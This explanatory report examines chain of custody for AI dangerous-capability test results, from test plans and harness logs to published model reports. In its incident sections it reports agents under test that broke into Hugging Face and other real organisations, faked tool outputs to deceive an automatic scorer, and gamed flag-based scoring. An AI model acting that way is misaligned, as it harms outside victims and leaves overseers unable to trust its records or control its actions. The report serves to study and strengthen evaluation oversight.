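# Chain of custody for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models: from the test query to the published report

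## What is a chain of custody, and what would one prove about an AI test?

A chain of custody is a running record of who held a piece of evidence, when it passed to the next holder, and what each holder did with it. Police and forensic laboratories keep these records so that a court can trust, for example, that the powder presented as evidence came from the suspect's car. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give substantial help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI companies publish results from these tests, which influence whether a company releases a model and how it guards it. Readers outside the company see the published number but usually not what the model wrote, so they have to trust everyone who handled the result before publication.

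### The tests and the people who run them

Many of the tests resemble an exam. Researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators keep many of the hazardous questions private, but harmless examples show the format. A biology question might describe a failed attempt to grow baker's yeast in water at 80 degrees Celsius, and the model would have to work out that the heat killed the yeast. In a chemistry question, the model might have to choose the correct explanation, from four options, of why chemists pour acid into water and never water into acid. Cyber tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the organisers plant a weakness in a practice computer and hide a short string of text behind it. The model gets a command line and a fixed number of attempts to find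 the string. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists Cybench, a collection of 40 such tasks.

Real evaluations take the same form but concern something more dangerous than yeast. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers biological knowledge, including the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, and the ability to design and troubleshoot biology experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes exam-style tests from another method, uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

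Companies tie the results to thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such threshold, which a model crosses if it enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The company that set this threshold names public question sets as a preliminary check but doesn't specify what score would cross it. Someone therefore has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and anyone who wants to check that judgement needs more than the model's percentage score.

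Developers do much of this testing in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical two-stage process in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then assess the safeguards. Governments also test models, the UK through its AI Security Institute and the US through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents under test took action against real people. On 1 October, the institute announced that most evaluation work could resume. Independent evaluators, including the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, also run tests, but their time with a model can be very short. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days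 with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Developers present the results in a model report, or "system card", which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (McCaslin et al., 2025) describes as public documentation of a developer's safety testing. McCaslin and colleagues criticize these reports for frequently omitting basic details of method. They add that even a highly detailed report may not let an outsider repeat the test, because the test may involve a private version of the model or private questions. If nobody else can repeat a test, readers have to rely on the record of the one time it was run, rather than on replication as they would elsewhere in science.

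### Custody in courts and forensic laboratories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *chain of custody* in its glossary of security terms as a process that tracks evidence through collection, safeguarding and analysis by documenting each person who handled it, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. In the international forensic vocabulary, which NIST reprints on its *Chain Of Custody* page, the record covers an item from its collection "to its final return or disposal".

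Suppose a police officer seizes a phone at 14:10 on a Tuesday, seals it in a numbered bag and signs the label. At 16:00 she hands it to an evidence clerk, who also signs and records storage as the reason for the transfer. On Friday a technician signs the bag out, breaks the seal, copies the phone's memory, records which software made the copy, and reseals the phone under a new number. Months later, anyone can read the entries in order and check for periods that nobody accounts for. If there is a gap, the defence can suggest that somebody swapped the phone or changed its data during that time. The court may then rule the phone inadmissible or give it less weight as evidence.

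Chain of custody also works for things that can't be sealed in an evidence bag. *Chain Of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies it to systems and data, and recommends that operators log every transaction so that a break in custody leaves evidence.

The phone's paperwork proves only that this is the phone from Tuesday and that its known handlers account for everything that has happened to it since. It has no bearing on whether the messages on the phone are true.

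### Why a test result needs a longer record

Unlike the phone, which existed before the officer arrived, a test result has to be produced. An evaluator gives a model an input under certain settings, then passes the output to a grader (the person, program or second model that turns an answer into a score). A different input, model, setting or grader can produce a different result, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

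*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily test conditions can change a model's results. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's answers, but outputs vary even when an evaluator sets it to zero. One cause is the way the provider's servers batch requests together. Two providers can also serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of single attempts. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who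 has only one of them cannot tell how many attempts it reflects.

Evaluators also alter the questions. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, as open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions are not comparable, and outsiders can know this only if someone documents the change.

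A laboratory can often keep half of a blood sample and test it again, but an evaluator who repeats an AI test gets new answers and may find that the developer has since replaced the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that outside evaluators need continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it. A custody record for an AI test therefore has to document how the result was produced, much as a laboratory notebook does, as well as who handled the files afterwards.

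### Four ways for a record to be good, or to fail

People who call a test record "reliable" may mean any of four things, and a record can be reliable in the first three senses but not the last. Suppose an evaluator asks a hypothetical model called Heron 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions and publishes a score of 41.

Authenticity means that a record is what people present it as and comes from the source they name. If a configuration mistake sent all 100 questions to a smaller, weaker model in Heron's family, the result would not be an authentic record of Heron's answers, even with good questions and no missing or altered files.

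A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made. Suppose the evaluator tested the right Heron and it scored 48. A week later, an employee opens the file and changes seven marks from "right" to "wrong". The source is genuine and every answer is still there, but the score is now 41.

Completeness means that the record leaves out nothing that belongs in it, including whole runs (a run is one pass of the model through the set of questions). If an evaluator ran the set five times, got scores of 41, 55, 57, 58 and 60, and handed over only the files from the run that scored 41, each file would be genuine and untouched, but the record would be incomplete. Financial auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper describes an invented firm whose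 AI agent sends emails. The agent's log carries valid signatures and every entry verifies, but it lists only three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, a separate system, shows four from the agent's account.

More careful checking of the log would not have found the fourth email. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two histories, one in which the agent breaks no rule and one in which it also sends a forbidden email and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both, so no check that uses only the log can tell them apart. Someone other than the agent has to keep a second record.

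A test is valid if it measures the capability that its authors make claims about, so validity depends more on the test than on the files. Suppose Heron's safeguards are on during the test, so that it declines 45 of the 100 questions, and the grader marks every refusal as a wrong answer. The evaluator then concludes that Heron lacks the skill. The record is authentic, unaltered and complete, but the conclusion is wrong because the test partly measured willingness to answer. A good record would at least let a critic discover the problem here, because it would include the refusals.

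Validity is a common weakness in AI testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Almost all had a weakness in how they defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers or drew conclusions, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact figures may not apply to companies' private weapons-related tests, because the sample came from research conferences, and agreement between two people coding the same article was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). A chain of custody cannot fix a badly designed test. Even a sound cyber score does not measure danger, because *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* distinguishes capability on test tasks from autonomous cyber risk in the real world, which such tasks do not estimate.

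A chain of custody can prove, at best, that a published number follows from what a particular model did in a particular test, with nothing altered or left out. It can't prove that the model is safe, but most readers of a model report today can establish much less than this.

### Digests and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography do for files roughly what the numbered seal and the signed label do for the phone.

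A digest is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function, which is a fixed mathematical procedure, computes it from the whole file and returns a string of set length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing a single "right" to "wrong" gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An evaluator could send the digest of the Heron files to an outside party on the evening of the test. A year later, anyone with the files could compute the digest again and compare the two. Whoever keeps the files must not be able to change the stored digest, because a person who can replace both leaves no mismatch to find.

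A digital signature also links a file to its signer. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the file's digest to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

In the Heron cases, a digest stored elsewhere on the evening of the test would expose the flipped marks. A signature would help with authenticity by showing which organisation vouched for the file, unless someone had stolen the signing key. It would not reveal that the wrong model had answered, because an evaluator who did not know this would have signed in good faith. Neither tool would reveal the four missing runs or the miscounted refusals.

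Some current test software lacks even these basic tools. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, describes a release that produces unsigned reports, which anyone in the chain could edit. Its developers plan to add digests of the test specification and the model identifiers, and a signature over the finished report. Engineers can also protect a long series of records at once by linking many digests in structures such as hash chains and Merkle trees.

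### From plan to publication in eight steps

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide that divides an evaluation into three parts: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A chain of custody needs a finer division because the evidence changes hands or form more often than these three parts show.

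1. Test plan. The evaluator writes down what the test should show, which questions and settings it will use, and how it will score the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts it as best practice to review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work with the model begins.
2. Model supplied. The developer gives the evaluator access to a particular version. Outside evaluators often get only what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access: they can send queries and read outputs, but they cannot inspect the model itself.
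3. Probe sent. A probe is one question or task. The harness, the software around the model, adds instructions and any tools, and sends it off.
4. Response logged. The harness saves the model's output, together with any tool calls and their results. This full record of one probe is the transcript, and the log is the file or database that holds all the transcripts of a run.
5. Transcript scored. A grader reads the transcript and turns it into a mark.
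6. Scores combined. The evaluator turns hundreds or thousands of marks into a few figures, such as an average or a success rate over ten attempts.
7. Report drafted. Authors select figures, interpret them, and remove details that are too hazardous or too commercially sensitive to print.
8. Report published. The developer issues its model report, or the evaluator posts its own findings.

The custodian at each step is the party that holds the records. When an outside evaluator does the testing, work passes between organisations in at least steps 2 to 4. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator sends it probes, and the answers come back, often from the developer's own servers. Each side could then keep a record that the other does not control. When a developer tests its own model, the work may never pass to another organisation. All eight records can then come from the same company, and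 its signature on them would show only that it vouches for its own account.

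## Where can the path from query to report break?

Even when one company controls all eight steps, other parties can reach the records or the machines that produce them. A cloud host owns the servers on which many tests run, so a fault or a dishonest employee there can change what the harness saves. An intruder with a stolen password can edit files. The tested model can interfere too if it has tools, because it then runs commands in the same environment that produces the record of its behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI faked some of the outputs in their own transcripts. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools as it goes.)

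Most failures can happen without an attacker. For example, a designer might write a task that nobody can solve, or a technician might leave a network connection open. Self-interest can affect choices such as which runs to count or which findings to call confidential. The table lists the main failures at each step and who can notice them today.

| Step | What can fail, and through whom | Property lost | Who could notice today |
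|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test plan | The evaluator includes tasks that nobody can solve, or picks tasks to suit a conclusion | Validity | Other users of the same tasks, if the tasks are public |
| 2. Model supplied | The developer or its cloud host serves a different version, by mistake or on purpose | Authenticity | Staff who run the servers |
| 3. Probe sent | The evaluator or a contractor sets up the network or tools differently from the written plan | Authenticity, validity | Anyone who reads the network logs, or an outside victim |
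| 4. Response logged | A crash or reset erases part of a transcript | Completeness | Anyone with a second record of the same events |
| 4. Response logged | The tested model fakes a tool's output | Authenticity | A reader who sees that the output does not fit the command |
| 4. Response logged | An intruder, a host or an employee edits the stored log | Integrity | Anyone with an earlier copy or digest |
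| 5. Transcript scored | The grader accepts an answer that the model got by cheating, or marks a refusal as inability | Validity | People with access to the transcripts |
| 6. Scores combined | The developer or evaluator leaves out unwelcome runs | Completeness | Colleagues who know of the other runs |
| 7. Report drafted | The developer has a finding removed as hazardous or confidential | Completeness | The people who wrote the draft |
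| 8. Report published | The publisher changes a figure on its website without notice | Integrity | Anyone who saved the earlier page |

A faked tool output counts here as a failure of authenticity, although it looks like tampering. The output is already false when the harness saves it, and a digest reveals only changes made to the log after that, so the digest would still match.

Few of the people in the last column are independent of those who could cause the failure. An outsider can detect changes to a web page by comparing it with a saved copy, and some publishers date their changes, as OpenAI (2026) did on the page that first announced the July incident. To detect most of the other failures in the table, an outsider would need transcripts, server records or network logs that developers and their contractors keep private.

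### What each party stands to gain

A developer has reasons to prefer a low hazard score. If a result crosses a threshold in its safety framework, it may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. It can also lower the score without falsifying any files. For example, Heron's developer could allow one attempt per task where ten would be reasonable, or give the model poor tools. But a company that sells to security teams may have a commercial reason to publish a high cyber score.

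An outside evaluator may gain press coverage, funding and influence on policy from a striking result, but usually needs the developer's permission for the next test, which is a reason to be gentle. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about these pressures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated the July incident for METR without payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and state at the top of the report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

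In the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that nobody should call the work independent when the researchers' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader praised the researchers and gave no example of a suppressed finding. But the researchers' own admission is good evidence that dependence on access can influence what evaluators write, even when they take no fee.

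Training can also make a model's score too high, even where the developer would have preferred a low one. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to earn the reward without doing the task as its designers intended, and it can do the same in a capability test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it occurs in all current frontier language models.

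### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cyber tasks in which a model must exploit a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. In July, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure full capability.

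The real conditions were very different. Wijk and his co-authors counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Their most common aim, according to their written reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

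OpenAI had received warnings for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and preserved its storage. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs during this period and failed to act on others.

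Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the first intrusion and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using a message board.

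The transcripts existed all along and included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI already had automatic monitors for such reasoning, but applied them mainly to its own staff's use of coding agents and much less to research tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate in hindsight, and the outside researchers did not assess it.

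Those researchers were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another independent group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and could request data but not fetch it themselves. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they used a second record, OpenAI's copy of the message board. Of 100 messages they drew at random, 15 concerned the attack, and they looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They found three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then looked for the transcripts behind about 300 attack-related messages and traced a quarter of them.

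In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. Some were already in the earlier set. The researchers repeated their test with a new sample of 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. They estimate that the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

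The board served as a check on these transcripts, as the mail gateway did for the email log in the example from Zhao and colleagues, but it was a weaker check because the agents could write to it. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, some agents also had administrator rights on the system that stored it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, but they cannot rule it out.

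Other gaps remained. When an agent's environment reset, the recent part of its transcript disappeared, so an estimated 3–4% of the activity is missing. Some transcripts also end early, and none has times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Nobody on the team could explain why a large share of the agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July. They also could not ask the research model new questions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

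At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool outputs that agents faked. In one, a command that should print the word "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments of this sort. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, which they expected to read the transcripts. Subtler fakes might have escaped notice, and the search that found the 96 missed several cases the researchers knew of from elsewhere.

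OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that transcripts supplied by OpenAI contain false outputs. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent rewrote a log after the event. The researchers found no such rewriting either. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with the company did not cover checking it, so outsiders have no way to resolve the apparent discrepancy.

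Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, so the researchers also relied on AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and an early search for deception missed the faked outputs. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate deception but doubt they would have caught it.

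The review was also narrow. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resemble ones that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period under review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7–13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the formal window opened on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards that appeared during training in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The outside review can therefore support a detailed account of only one week, and the public must rely on OpenAI's account for anything earlier or later.

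The incident also casts doubt on any ExploitGym score from those runs. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected flags without solving anything. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a correct flag did not prove skill. The agents wrongly believed that such a check existed, which may be why many of them kept looking for a way to make their answers appear legitimate instead of submitting them.

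### Open connections at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incident was in April.

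All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching its practice target, a fictional company, and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the remaining run, it scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

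Even if complete and unaltered, these logs could have misled an auditor, because they include the prompt, which contained a false statement about the test conditions. An auditor could have found the error by comparing the prompt with the network logs, or by reading what Claude wrote as it worked. In all four runs against the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. In the package run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The model in the last run, an internal test version, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions about the models from these three cases, which it did not set up as a comparison.

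Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents in only two days, but by then the earliest was about three months old. The company accepts that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Spot checks would probably not have been enough. The incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read a random 1% would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them.

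Anthropic could reconstruct from the transcripts what Claude did and the reasoning it wrote down. An outsider could not confirm that there were only six such runs, because Anthropic had selected and searched the files itself, with the contractor whose environment was at fault. The company promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the victims. It was also discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

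The open connections may also have distorted the results. If an agent fails a task because a faulty set-up kept it from reaching its practice target, the failure is weak evidence of its ability. A grader who saw only the final marks could have counted such runs as evidence that the agent was weak.

Meta had a similar case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company in an internal test, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta attributed this to Irregular, which had wrongly allowed the model to use the internet. A single supplier's error therefore made the documented test conditions false at two developers. Irregular has since said it has fixed the problems and is developing new standards for safe testing.

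METR has documented dozens of further cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

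## What has to be recorded while a test is running?

The transcripts from OpenAI's July incident lacked times for individual actions, and nobody could add them in August. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to record before sending the first probe. It helps to start by considering what people might dispute about the result a year later.

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a useful example because anyone can read its manual and change history. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such frameworks because evaluators who write their own logging code are more likely to make mistakes.

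### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect writes a log for each task it runs (UK AISI, *Log Files*). A header holds the run's status, configuration, overall results and token counts. The rest of the file contains the individual transcripts, which Inspect calls "samples". Each sample includes the question, the expected answer, the conversation, the score and a list of events such as model calls and tool calls. The table lists what a usable log needs and where Inspect stores each item, according to the field list in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*.

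| Field | Later dispute it would help settle | What Inspect keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Which model answered? | Model name, server address, any fallback model |
| Settings | How many attempts, and how much reasoning, did the evaluator allow? | Configuration at the start, and changes during the run |
| Prompts | Did the model see the question that the report describes? | Input and message history |
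| Raw request and response | Did the harness alter anything on the way out or back? | By default, the first few calls per model and all errors |
| Tool calls and results | Did the model do the work, and did its tools function? | Events in each sample |
| Timestamps | Did the test take place when the evaluator claims? | Start and end of the run and of each sample |
| Harness version | Would a later bug fix change the score? | Code version and versions of installed packages |
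| Retries | Did an earlier attempt disappear? | Errors that led to a retry, and a new file for a retried run |
| Errors | Did the model fail, or the equipment? | Error message and the point in the code where it arose |
| Refusals | Was the model unable to answer, or unwilling? | Reason the answer stopped, and optional warnings |
| Grader and its version | Who or what gave the mark, and on what grounds? | Grader's name, settings and model, and its explanation |

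The International Network also recommends recording the purpose of each run. Evaluators should label logs as debugging, development or final tests and note how the runs relate to one another. Inspect has tags for this, but evaluators have to fill them in.

### Entries that can mislead

A model's name does not always identify the model. In late September 2026, UK AISI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to Inspect, noted that DeepSeek had retired two model names and that a newer model, V4.1 Flash, now answered requests sent to them. Anyone who ran a test under one of those names before and after the switch would have tested two different models. A request that one model refuses can also go to a fallback model. If the log does not show this, readers could mistake a weaker model's answers to the most hazardous questions for the tested model's.

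A tester could also report a temperature setting that the model never received. Some recent OpenAI models reject a temperature setting unless the tester chooses a level of reasoning effort. Since September, Inspect has dropped the temperature in such cases and issued a warning.

The raw request would settle that question, but Inspect discards most raw requests unless the tester chooses to keep them. UK AISI says this default saves storage, and that a few calls are enough to confirm that the right data is being sent and received. That is sensible for debugging, but a dispute may concern a call whose raw request was not kept. Storage is also less of a concern now, because newer versions of Inspect store repeated content only once, which makes typical logs of agent tests about ten times smaller.

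The harness version matters because Inspect changes quickly. UK AISI released 31 versions between 11 August and 31 October 2026, and several of them changed how the software marks answers. Until early September, Inspect could count a garbled verdict from a grader model as "correct", and until mid-September it marked a correct multiple-choice letter as wrong if the letter was in bold. Inspect also stores an identifier for the exact version of the test code and flags any changes that the tester had not saved under that identifier. Without the flag, a reader might wrongly assume that the identified version was the one that ran.

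Until a fix in late September, two of Inspect's model-based graders could also mark answers with the wrong model when a tester ran one task against several models. In August, UK AISI added an option to require a separate grader, because without one the tested model could end up marking its own answers.

A score recorded on its own is hard to check, even when the right grader gave it. The grader has to find the answer in the model's output and compare it with the expected answer, and it can get either step wrong. For example, it might treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* therefore advises people who write their own graders to save both the extracted answer and the text it came from.

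Refusals can look like technical faults. Before 1 October, Inspect treated a sample as failed if OpenAI's service blocked the question under its policy on biological risk. It now records that a content filter stopped the answer, so the same block could count as an error in a September log and as a refusal in an October one. Under a combination of settings described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a run gets the status "success" however many of its samples had errors.

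### Retries and changes during a run

When a lost connection or similar fault interrupts a run, Inspect's basic retry command keeps the old log and writes a new one. Both logs share a task identifier, so a reader can connect them. The new run reuses the samples that had already finished.

Inspect's command for running a batch of tasks retries up to ten times and, by default, removes the logs of failed runs once the task succeeds, according to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*. A low score alone doesn't trigger a retry, but a person can mark samples as invalid, and the command will then run them again. Removing the logs is convenient for everyday work, but a crashed run may contain most of an attempt that an auditor would want to read. An evaluator who expects outside scrutiny should turn off the log removal, which takes a single option.

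An operator can also intervene while a test is running. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes how the operator can follow progress from another window, cancel a sample or a whole task, and change some of the limits. Since late August, operators have also been able to request interim scores. These controls save money when a test stalls, but they would also let someone stop a run when the interim scores point to an unwelcome result.

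Inspect does keep some record of such actions. An interrupted run still produces a log. The log header lists configuration changes, each with a name, a time and a reason, and each sample now includes the time and message limits that applied to it. Instructions that an operator sends to a running agent also appear in the transcript, according to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*.

### Editing a finished log

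Evaluators sometimes have good reason to change a log, such as correcting scores after finding a bug in the grader. Inspect has a function for this that keeps the original score and adds the new one to a history, with the editor's name, the time and a reason. It also adds an event to the sample and recalculates the overall result. A similar function for editing labels and notes preserves their original values.

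If the employee who lowered Heron's score by changing seven marks had used the score-editing function, the log would show each edit and the original mark. But the employee could also have opened the log with Inspect's general tools, changed the marks directly and saved the file over the old one. UK AISI documents this as an ordinary way to modify a log. This method adds nothing to the log's edit history, and it can change answers and prompts as well as scores.

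The provenance entries (the name, time and reason) are also easy to fake, because Inspect stores whatever name the editor types. Anyone who marks samples as invalid has to supply such an entry, but UK AISI lists no such requirement for reversing the decision. The edit history can also be wrong by accident. Until a fix on 28 October, it could describe part of a score's record as "UNCHANGED" after an editor had deleted it.

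The edit history therefore helps honest colleagues see why a number changed, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to hide a change. The published field list includes no digest or signature, only a tag from Amazon's storage service that helps stop two programs from overwriting each other's work but doesn't prevent deliberate edits. The simplest precaution is to leave the original file unchanged and save corrections in a copy. An outsider would also need tamper-evident storage to detect a silent replacement of the original.

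### Faults in the recording software

Protecting a finished log does not help if the harness recorded the wrong thing in the first place. UK AISI fixed several faults of this kind in autumn 2026:

- Agents could run commands in a way that bypassed the recording of the transcript (fixed on 28 October).
- If an agent's software later edited a message, the logged copy of the model's earlier input or output could change too (25 October).
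- When a conversation grew too long and Inspect shortened it, the original task could drop out of the recorded conversation (6 October).
- If one retry failed partway, the next could lose samples that an earlier attempt had completed (16 September).

The entries don't give the number of tests affected, so they are not evidence that any particular published result is wrong. UK AISI deserves credit for letting outsiders read about these faults, since a private harness could have similar ones that nobody outside the company hears about. But digests and signatures cannot reveal such a fault, just as they cannot reveal a faked tool output, so finding the fault requires a different record of the same events.

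### A second record from the developer

When an outside evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, every query passes through machines that the evaluator does not control. The developer can keep its own record of this traffic, which the evaluator cannot edit. The mail gateway served the same purpose for the email agent. The evaluator's log is equally useful, because without it the developer might claim that a damaging answer never occurred.

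The two records need a common identifier. AI providers attach an ID to each request and each response. Since 6 October, Inspect has logged both IDs, even when it does not keep the raw calls. It also logs the IDs of retried requests. Since 14 October, it has also kept the headers, the lines of technical information that come with a response.

To match the records, the evaluator could export its list of request IDs, and the developer could export every request from the evaluator's account in the same period, with the time, the exact model version that answered, the number of tokens, and digests of the request and response. Software would then pair the entries by ID and compare the details. Suppose Heron's evaluator has 100 transcripts but 104 request IDs, because four requests timed out and the harness sent them again. If the developer's list also has 104 entries and the details agree, neither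 side could easily have added or removed an answer on its own. If the developer's list has 504 entries, the evaluator should explain the other 400.

Some mismatches will have ordinary causes. Inspect can reuse a saved response instead of sending the model a new request, which leaves the developer with no matching request. A service that relays requests between the two sides may assign its own IDs. Token counts can also differ. Until 19 October, Inspect undercounted tokens when one call led to several billed requests. The two sides should therefore agree before the test which differences to accept as normal.

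An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret may not want the developer to store them. The developer could delete the text and keep only the IDs, times, token counts and digests. But digests match only if both sides compute them from exactly the same data, so the evaluator would have to turn on full logging of raw requests and responses.

Matching the two logs will not reveal a tool output that an agent has faked. The harness sends each tool's output back to the model as part of the next request, so both logs will contain the same fake. Matching also adds little when a developer tests its own model and holds both logs.

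### What different kinds of test need

These log fields cover what passes between a harness and a model. That is most of the evidence in a question-and-answer test, but much less of the evidence in a test run in a laboratory or on a practice network.

| Kind of test | Keep from before the test | Keep from during the test | Keep from the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set in biology or chemistry | Exact questions, answer key, and which questions the evaluator used for tuning | Every prompt, answer, refusal and retry | Grader's instructions, extracted answers and explanations |
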